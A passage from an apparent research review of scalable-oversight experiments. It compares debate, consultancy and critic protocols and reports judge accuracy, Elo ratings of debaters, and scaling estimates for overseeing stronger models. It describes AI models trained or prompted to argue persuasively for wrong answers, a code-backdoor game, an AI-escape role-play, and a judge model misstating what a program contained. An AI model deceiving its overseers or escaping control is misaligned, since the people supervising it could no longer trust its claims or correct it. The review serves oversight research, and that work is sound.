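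The totals combine two opposite effects. When the strong model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in debate than in consultancy, where they tended to agree with the consultant. When it had chosen the right answer, debate made judges somewhat less accurate, because an equally able opponent was arguing for the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues consider the first effect more important for training, since a judge who approves of a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

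How the two effects balance depends on how often the strong model is right. If debate gains G points of accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong and loses C points on those it gets right, then debate comes out ahead overall only when

G / C > a / (1 − a)

| Questions | Strong model's accuracy (a) | Points debate must gain when the model is wrong for each point it loses when the model is right |
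|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | 88% | 7.3 |
| Text, nothing hidden | 84% | 5.3 |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 |

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the required ratio would be 99. So open consultancy becomes harder to beat as models improve, even if debate catches many of their remaining errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a protocol detects rare mistakes, which is one reason later work has looked for alternatives.

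The cases where an open consultant chose the wrong answer are limited evidence, because a model tends to choose wrongly on hard questions, where judges would struggle under any protocol. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why judges did worse against wrong open consultants than against consultants assigned to the wrong answer. The setup also differs from open consultancy as Roger defined it, because nobody had trained the consultant to be convincing and the judge, not the consultant, gave the final answer.

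### Hearing both sides without a reply

Another way to make the baseline fairer is to keep the assigned answers but let the judge hear the case for each. Arnesen and colleagues did this in two intermediate conditions to separate the effects of hearing both cases, comparing them and seeing replies.

Their speakers came from the same small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on transcripts of earlier debates or consultancies, including those from Michael and colleagues, and then trained it on its own arguments. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech. The judge stated its confidence at the end of every resulting exchange, and training favoured the version that led to higher confidence in the speaker's side, whether or not that side was correct. Debaters trained against copies of themselves, while consultants trained to convince a judge who heard no one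 else.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts to correct its tendency to agree too readily and its poor calibration. The fine-tuned judge sided with the fully trained consultant 50% of the time, which is the right rate when the consultant is right half the time. This removed much of the disadvantage that consultancy has with an agreeable judge. The judge then decided 433 questions from the hard part of QuALITY, again without seeing the story.

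| Condition | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer, right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the two confidence scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, read together, with replies | 77% |

Ensembling helps because it cancels the judge's general tendency to believe or disbelieve the speaker. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after reading the case for A, and gives answer B a 70% chance after reading the case for B. In single consultancy the judge accepts both answers, so it is right once and wrong once. The average of the two judgments depends only on the difference in strength between the two cases. Here it gives A a 55% chance, so the judge picks A.

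Double consultancy lets the judge compare arguments for both answers, so debate's remaining lead should reflect only the debaters' replies to each other. Debate led single consultancy by 9 points and double consultancy by 2.

Even those 2 points may not come from refutation, because the speakers' training also differed. Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants only for single consultancy and used the ensembled and double versions only for testing, so the consultants never had to look better than a rival during training. Over the course of training, the consultants came to quote 70% fewer words, although that trend was barely significant, while the debaters came to quote 96% more. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first.

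This could severely limit the comparison, but a second experiment nearly supplies the missing control. Arnesen and colleagues trained further models to give only one speech each. Nobody can reply in a one-turn debate, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant. Yet judges were as accurate in one-turn debates as in two-turn debates.

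The trained debaters' advantage seems to come from learning to argue before a judge who also hears the other side. Replies had no measurable benefit. If the consultants had trained for double consultancy, they would in effect have trained for one-turn debate, and the remaining gap would probably have shrunk further. The flaw in the comparison makes refutation look more useful than it was.

These results don't show that refutation is useless in general, because an 8-billion-parameter model may be poor at it or the judge may ignore it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The effect of training also favours debate. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points between the first and the fully trained debater, but showed no clear trend as the consultants were trained. The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the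 same models, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51).

The same data allow a rough comparison with open consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues had the debate model, before its self-play training, choose which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. A judge who always deferred to that choice would have scored 66%, lower than the judge accuracy in any of the four conditions. This result may not tell us much about deference in general, since the model was small and had been trained to defend answers rather than find them. But debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on the questions where the model chose the right answer, and by 3.7 points where it chose the wrong one. These differences are small but consistent with Kenton and colleagues'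 results.

### People supervising a model that is usually right

The open consultancy experiments described so far used models as judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. They asked about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would rarely know the answers already.

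In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, chatting with GPT-3.5 about each one. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, so their condition mixes open and double consultancy.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
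| People after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Overall, the assisted participants scored 71%, significantly less than they would have by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but when the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges, but here there was no matching loss when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is a reason for a further test more than a firm result.

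Some of the apparent catches were also accidental. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat.

The second experiment gave supervisors much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it.

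Doing the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people took support for any part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. Ten others did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 assisted participants. Ten people are too few to prove much about averages, but the result suggests some supervisors would do better to form a view before they see the model's answer. This misplaced confidence is easy to miss in assigned consultancy, because a judge who knows the consultant is wrong half the time has less reason to trust it.

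In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people supervising a modern frontier model had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy. Their protocols were simple and did not include a full debate, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence about how debate would perform. Elasky and colleagues have since used open consultancy as the baseline for their critic, with models as judges.

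Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the most encouraging result with human supervisors, Bowman and colleagues' finding that people and a model together outscored either alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged one or none. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But it is consistent with participants answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. A person who did this could outscore the model without ever catching it in a mistake, and would lose that advantage once the model knew everything the person did.

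## Does the gain come from the protocol or from a stronger model?

A weak judge can gain a lot from a strong model under almost any rules. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. If Flash submitted Pro's answers without checking them, its score would rise by 50 points. An experimenter who added a debate and compared the result with Flash working alone could mistakenly credit the debate with those 50 points.

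Consultancy with the same strong model makes it possible to split the gain in two:

debate − judge alone = (consultancy − judge alone) + (debate − consultancy)

The first difference on the right measures the value of hearing from a strong model at all, and the second measures what an opponent adds. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-source experiment, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both GPT-4-Turbo and human judges. For GPT-4-Turbo, consultancy accounted for 6 of those points, and moving from consultancy to debate added the other 22. For people, the split was 18 and 10, so the total doesn't show which part is larger. The split also depends on the consultancy baseline, and GPT-4-Turbo's 6 points are probably too low because it agreed so readily with consultants who were defending wrong answers.

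Experimenters can also keep the rules fixed and change the models. Strengthening the debaters or weakening the judge widens the gap between them, but the two changes may affect accuracy differently. A stronger debater may be better at defending the truth, or better at lying. A weaker judge has more to gain from help but may not be able to follow it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses the same debater in every experiment, so the gap varies only with the judge. To study the effect of debater strength, researchers need a way to measure it.

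### Rating debaters by their wins

Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. It turns wins and losses into a single skill score for each player. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should persuade the judge in this share of their debates:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters with equal Elo ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. A 100-point lead raises the stronger debater's expected win rate to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. Only the difference between ratings affects these percentages, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of one debater, a plain version of Claude 2.1, to zero.

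Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament. Each was a GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude model, and many used extra sampling or a round of criticism to improve their arguments. Each debater met four others of similar standing, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, every pair debated the questions twice, swapping sides. This produced 80 win rates, and the researchers chose the ratings that predicted them with the smallest squared error.

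These ratings need no answer key, because they depend only on whom the judge believed. To connect persuasiveness with truth, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to give each debater two further ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When two copies of a model debate each other, the advantage determines how often the judge is right. By the formula, the 76% accuracy that GPT-4-Turbo reached as a judge of its own best debaters corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points.

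Khan and colleagues tested this by having copies of each debater argue on a separate set of 400 questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher tournament ratings. Which model a debater used predicted its persuasiveness better than any technique for improving its arguments. Averaged over three judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated −60 even when a scoring model picked the best of 16 candidate arguments, which was lower than Claude 2.1 with a single attempt. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 candidates was rated 141.

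In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Selecting the most persuasive arguments helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve at defending incorrect ones. Michael and colleagues had seen debate and consultancy diverge in the same way when comparing human speakers with GPT-4. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters improved judge accuracy, but training consultants did not clearly improve it.

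Part of the decline is arithmetic, because a judge who agrees with assigned consultants more than half the time must make some mistakes. Debate has no such limit on accuracy, so the contrast between the two trends exaggerates how differently persuasion works in the two protocols. This arithmetic does not explain the upward trend for debate.

The gain may still come partly from the text hidden from the judge. Stronger debaters quoted more and longer verified passages, and GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo. If debaters on QuALITY are "stronger" largely because they quote better, we learn less from the tournament about debates with nothing to quote.

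People seem to rank debaters somewhat differently than models do. Khan and colleagues had human judges read debates by two weaker debaters, a Claude 2.1 version rated 79 and the GPT-3.5-Turbo version rated −60. The judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo's debates, as the trend predicts. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, even though the two ratings differ by 139 points. The questions differed between these tests, so the comparison is rough.

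### A weaker trend on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues held a similar tournament across their text tasks, with Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 as debaters. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the main judge. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. On tasks where the judge could see everything, debaters' ratings and judge accuracy both varied less, and the advantage of being right did not clearly grow with a debater's rating.

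They call the overall effect relatively small and suspect that Khan and colleagues' finding may not generalize well beyond QuALITY. Their own test was limited because each debater gave only an opening argument and never answered its opponent.

The two sets of ratings are not on the same scale. Kenton and colleagues fitted their ratings by a different method and replaced the 400 in the formula with 500, so a 100-point lead predicts a 61% win rate on their scale instead of 64%. Ratings also depend on the judge. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, which Kenton and colleagues think may reflect a preference for writing from a judge's own model family.

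In both tournaments, the main judge was at least as capable as any of the debaters. The stronger debaters were only closer to the judge's ability, whereas scalable oversight is about debaters who are more capable than the judge. Both teams also tried weaker judges, and accuracy still rose with debater strength, but the gains were clearest on tasks where text was hidden from the judge.

### What happens as the gap widens?

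In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave the overseer and the overseen separate ratings in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it can play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once it plays as well as the game allows.

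In debates on TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at getting a wrong answer past the judge. QuALITY and the logic puzzles gave similar results, while on BoolQ capability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues regard the result for debaters as expected in an adversarial game, presumably because extra skill helps the honest side as much as the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because they found that extra skill helped the honest side more.

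A flat line for debaters also means that the predicted result of a single debate depends almost entirely on how capable the judge is. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide on its own, because two pairs of models with the same gap could have very different chances of success.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well oversight would work in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The estimated rates were lower for wider gaps.

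Debate ranks first, but these figures don't show that it works best when the gap is wide. A judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, and debate's single-stage win rate of 51.7% is less than two points above chance. The figures also rest on extrapolated lines and on models that were only prompted to deceive.

### Adding a critic while keeping the strong model

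The tournaments varied the debaters' strength but had no open consultancy for comparison. Elasky and colleagues included one in an experiment where the judge could see everything. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. In consultancy, it then defended that answer in two speeches. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which declared whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for its view in two rounds. A weaker judge from the same model family decided whether the answer was correct.

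The proposer's answers were generally the same in both conditions. A strong model had therefore already given and defended an answer before the critic appeared, and it had chosen that answer rather than being assigned a false one. Two potential confounds remain, because the critic adds a second contribution from the strong model and makes the transcript longer.

The code task used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to check whether a program worked. The logic task used ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

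Elasky and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. In the larger Qwen pairing, about 74% of the proposer's programs were correct, so a judge that approved all of them would be about 74% accurate. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.42, because its F1 on incorrect programs would be zero.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Solved alone | Debate's lead over consultancy, in macro-F1 points |
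|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings gained. The gap was 8.5 points in the larger Qwen pairing, where debate helped a lot, and 8.7 points in the gpt-oss pairing, where debate produced no detectable gain. In the last two rows, the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

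Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject correct answers more often. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, judges caught more of the strong model's errors but lost some accuracy when it was right. The difference is probably because the opponent in those debates always had to attack the strong model's answer, while this critic could agree with it.

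### When does the critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose that two conditions must both hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims rather than treat them as one more opinion to summarize.

The first condition held clearly in the larger Qwen pairing. The critic's macro-F1, calculated from its error counts, was about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the judge looking at the answer alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this more obvious measure did not distinguish the pairings with a gain from those without.

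To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The table shows these results for correct verdicts alongside the judge's and critic's accuracy, calculated from their error counts. The problem sets differ slightly between columns.

| Strong model / judge | Judge's accuracy, consultancy | Judge's accuracy, debate | Critic's own accuracy | Correct verdicts with checking, consultancy → debate |
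|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.1% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 67% → 53% |

In one example of useful checking, a programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only if s was below n or above the maximum, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge constructed a failing case that neither the proposer nor the critic had tried, and rejected the program.

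The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic warned that the program failed when n = 0. The judge replied, in a table, that the program had a special rule for that case. The program had no such rule, and the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The accuracy columns show that in the three pairings where debate helped, recording the critic's verdict would have been within 3 points of the judge's accuracy, and in the larger Qwen pairing it would have been slightly better. Judges could have achieved much of the gain by adopting the strong model's second opinion. The checking rates suggest that they did more than defer, but checking seldom made them much more accurate than the critic.

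A judge who checks claims should resist a dishonest critic better than one who defers, but we can't tell from Elasky and colleagues' results how much better. The researchers told both speakers that the review was collaborative and that both could win, and nobody trained the critic to mislead the judge.

Elasky and colleagues describe their conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairings, not an established law. Both conditions hold in the three successful pairings and both fail in the other two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The logic puzzles are also much harder than the programming problems, which makes it difficult to separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in ability. The checking rates come from one model's reading of the transcripts, and no human verified them.

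### Changing only the judge

In the clearest test of judge strength, Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the larger Qwen pairing with the 122B model that had served as proposer and critic. They reused every answer and speech from the original debates and collected only new verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt for both judges. They had noticed the judge inventing bugs in correct programs that both speakers had approved, and suspected that instructions in the original prompt encouraged it. The simpler prompt left out these instructions, which were to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards approval when in doubt.

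| Macro-F1 | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Debate's lead | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.019 (not significant) |

With the original prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 when the judge was the stronger 122B model. Debate's score stayed near 0.835, while consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.805 because that judge could find many of the proposer's mistakes without a critic.

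In all four columns, the judge does about as well as the critic after a debate, whichever model is the judge, and about as well as its own checking allows after a consultancy. Debate's lead is therefore roughly the critic's skill at checking answers minus the judge's. On this reading, most of the original 0.140 came from a difference in skill between two models, and debate passed the stronger model's skill to the weaker one.

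A method that brings a weak judge up to the level of a strong critic would still be useful, because nobody will have a stronger trusted judge to swap in when models outperform every available supervisor. The 35B judge scored 0.833 with debate, higher than the 122B model's 0.805 with consultancy. But we shouldn't expect the same gain from adding a critic to a judge that is already as capable as the critic.

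Changing the prompt had nearly as large an effect as one might expect from changing the model. A simpler prompt raised the 35B judge's consultancy score by 0.082 and barely changed its debate score, which halved debate's lead over consultancy to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues had expected the simpler prompt to help mainly with debate. They now think the original instructions made the smaller judge reject too many correct programs when no critic offered a second view.

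The effect of upgrading the judge also depends on the prompt. The upgrade reduced debate's lead by 0.107 with the original prompt but by only 0.054 with the simpler one, so the original lead can't be divided into a fixed share due to judge strength and another due to the prompt.

### Which number is the effect of debate?

With the same debates, debate's lead over consultancy can be 0.140 or 0.019, depending on the judge and its prompt. Elasky and colleagues treat 0.073 as the more reliable figure for the 35B judge, which seems right because the simpler prompt gave that judge its best score under both protocols. The prompt that produced the 0.140 lead inflated it by lowering the judge's score more under consultancy than under debate.

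The figures for the 122B judge are more relevant to what a critic adds when it is no more capable than the judge, and they suggest a small gain at most. Readers need both protocols' scores to see this, since debate's lead can shrink when debate gets worse or when the baseline gets better.

With the gpt-oss judge, the simpler prompt lowered the score in both protocols, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format, so a simpler prompt isn't always fairer. Debate gave no significant gain with this judge under either prompt. Elasky and colleagues didn't rerun the logic pairings or the smaller Qwen pairing with the simpler prompt, so the leads of 14.0 and 15.7 points on logic may also depend on wording. The judge swap covers only one pairing. They tried another on the smaller Qwen pairing but discarded the results because the new judge kept repeating itself.

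A weaker judge can also make debate look worse. When Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to several judges, debate's advantage over consultancy grew with the judge's ability, probably because the story was hidden from the judges. A more capable judge still can't look up what a consultant leaves out, so its consultancy score hardly improves, but it can make better use of two competing sets of quotations. In Elasky and colleagues' tasks, where the pattern was reversed, a more capable judge can check the answer for itself.

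Judge strength can change which protocol wins. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the paper reports that this procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges. The proposed explanation is that weak judges can follow an agreed chain of steps more easily than they can settle an argument between two capable opponents. A second pair of models showed no significant variation in judge ability, so the evidence for this pattern comes from only one pair.

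These results suggest that, on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, debate helps most when the judge can check a critic's claim but could not have found the problem alone. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B may have been below that range, and the 122B judge was close to its upper end. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same debates to many judges, ranging from very weak to as strong as the critic.

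## Do longer transcripts and extra samples explain the gain?

A second speaker adds text to the transcript. If every speaker gets 150 words a turn, a three-round debate contains up to 900 words and a three-round consultancy only 450. The debate judge would have twice as much text to read even if the two speakers never contradicted each other. Experimenters usually control for this by matching transcript length, but other budgets can also differ between conditions.

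The judge reads a certain number of words, and in a hidden-source setting some of them are quotations, which can be far more useful to it than the rest. The speakers also generate many tokens that the judge never sees, including their private reasoning and, with best-of-N, every candidate argument that the scoring model doesn't select. The judge uses tokens of its own when it reasons before a verdict or takes the majority of several verdicts.

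The main experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how matching one budget can leave another unequal. They limited each argument to 150 words for debaters and 300 for consultants, so three rounds of either protocol came to at most 900 words. They generated 48 candidates for each argument to be fairly sure of having 16 of acceptable length to choose from. They asked debaters for about 100 words and consultants for about 200.

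| Budget for one transcript | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Most words of argument the judge can read | 900 | 900 |
| Most words defending the right answer | 450 | 900 or none |
| Arguments the judge reads | 6 | 3 |
| Candidate arguments generated | 288 | 144 |
| Words in all candidates, at the requested length | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| Passages of private reasoning | 288 | 144 |

The two protocols give the judge the same number of words to read, and the models write the same number of words of argument. But debate involves twice as many drafts and passages of private reasoning, and half of them support the wrong answer.

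A limit on total words cannot remove the difference in the second row. With 900 words, a debate judge reads a 450-word case for each side, while a consultancy judge reads one 900-word case. Cutting the consultant to 450 words would make the cases equally long but halve what the judge reads. Double consultancy can match debate on both case length and total words, because its two consultants can each have 450 words.

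### Shorter debates between people

Michael and colleagues let each human debater write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and doubled both limits for consultants. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every round they added. A judge who had assigned 80% to the right answer would need another round to raise that to about 83% to break even.

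| Average, human speakers | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Newly quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 |
| Judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. The 68% matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters used more of their allowance in each round, so the difference in text was smaller. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, which makes debates 89% as long. The same calculation for quotations gives the reported 61%.

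Extra text therefore can't explain debate's 10-point lead in accuracy over consultancy with human speakers, because judges read somewhat less in debates and saw much less of the story. The scores, which combine accuracy with a penalty for extra rounds, also favour debate. On average, judges in consultancies scored below the −1 they would have received for saying 50% at the start and stopping.

This doesn't show that consultancies would have done even worse at the length of a debate. Judges continued when they were unsure, so a consultancy's length partly reflects the judge's doubts. Judges may also have stopped some debates too soon. Of the wrong debate verdicts, 25% came after a single round, before either side could answer the other, compared with 8% of the wrong consultancy verdicts.

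Equal limits also don't guarantee equal evidence. GPT-4 had the same allowance as the human speakers, but in debates it used only 127 of the 500 characters allowed for new quotations in each round, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. Its debates were longer than the human ones, at 3.8 rounds, but contained about half as much new evidence.

### Longer arguments persuade model judges

Khan and colleagues introduced strict word limits because they couldn't tell whether some of their improvements were real. Having a debater revise its argument after criticism raised its win rate but made the argument longer. They tested the effect of length in a tournament of six debaters, created by asking Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings rose with length when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Models also missed their targets, sometimes by 70 words, so in later experiments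 Khan and colleagues rejected arguments outside a fixed range and shortened some when too few fell within it.

Trials with human judges also tested the effect of length. One compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. The next gave consultants twice the debaters' word count, to test whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer. Debate still beat consultancy, as it did in every trial that included both. That trial had only 16 questions, but the larger main test used the same limits and gave the same result.

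Doubling the consultant's word limit to match the total length of a debate could lower the consultancy baseline when the judge is a model. If longer speeches are more persuasive, a 300-word speech for the wrong answer should mislead the judge more often than a 150-word one. In debate, both sides have the same limit, so this bias should largely cancel out. To check whether the baseline falls, an experimenter would have to run consultancy at both lengths with the same judge.

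### Do extra rounds help?

If debate helped judges by giving them more to read, we would expect longer debates to help more. Khan and colleagues ran both protocols for up to six rounds on 400 questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the debates went on, while GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds for their main experiments to give debaters time to criticize each other and respond, not to maximize accuracy.

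Consultancy improved with more rounds. Consultants became less persuasive for both right and wrong answers, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the judge asking more questions and becoming less inclined to agree. Extra rounds therefore tended to shrink debate's lead. They also added more interaction with the judge, which ordinary debates lacked because the judge only read them.

Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate, because later rounds let a debater expose an opponent's mistakes. Models trained to debate might use those rounds better, although when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, a second turn didn't help the judges.

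These results make transcript length an unlikely explanation for debate's lead over consultancy. They don't support the same conclusion about debate's lead over a judge who answers alone, because that judge reads no transcript, and even one round can contain the decisive quotation.

### Do extra samples help?

Best-of-N uses more computation on each argument without making the transcript longer. Khan and colleagues tried values of N up to 32. Debaters became more persuasive as N rose to 16, after which GPT-4-Turbo levelled off. The N = 32 version also used a higher sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, so N may not be the only cause of the plateau.

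They also compared two ways of spending a similar number of model calls. Picking the best of 16 arguments made debaters more persuasive than a three-step process: picking the best of four arguments, choosing among eight critiques, and picking the best of four revisions. So the number of calls isn't enough to describe a sampling budget.

Both protocols get 16 candidates per argument, so neither has an advantage in attempts. But more persuasive speakers helped the judge in debate and misled it in consultancy, so debate's lead will be larger with 16 candidates than with one. We therefore shouldn't expect single attempts to produce the 22-point lead that heavily selected arguments produced with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

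Kenton and colleagues found a much weaker effect in debate, where going from one candidate to four made debaters more persuasive but did not significantly improve judge accuracy. We would expect this if selection helps the honest and dishonest sides equally.

The two teams also selected arguments differently. Khan and colleagues used the judge model to score each candidate against a placeholder opponent, while Kenton and colleagues had the debater model compare four candidates directly. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments with GPT-4-Base but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and improved less clearly with debater skill. Part of the benefit of sampling in their experiment therefore seems to come from testing arguments on a copy of the judge, rather than from extra computing power.

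### More thinking by the judge

Kenton and colleagues normally asked judges for an answer with no reasoning. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning first, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suggest a weak judge may ignore better reasoning in the transcript when it writes out its own.

A judge can also use more computation by voting. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason about each debate three times and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by 4 points. Further votes didn't help. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but a judge misled by a consultant will usually make the same mistake each time. Giving both protocols the same number of extra votes would therefore widen debate's lead. Pooling human verdicts helped under every protocol. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same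 debate question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

More judges don't always help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of three to seven model judges, with voting or discussion, and no arrangement significantly improved the group's accuracy.

The judges in the 2024 experiments predate models that reason at length by default. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges with no arguments to read used an average of 12,500 to 25,900 tokens per verdict on an answer, depending on the judge. A lone judge that reasons at this length is a stronger baseline than one that answers immediately.

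Longer reasoning can also introduce errors. In one debate, the proposer's program was correct and the critic agreed, but the judge rejected it because of a supposed bug involving an index of −1. The line above the one it cited prevented that case. Errors like this led Elasky and colleagues to try their simpler prompt, but that prompt dropped several instructions at once, so the change in scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

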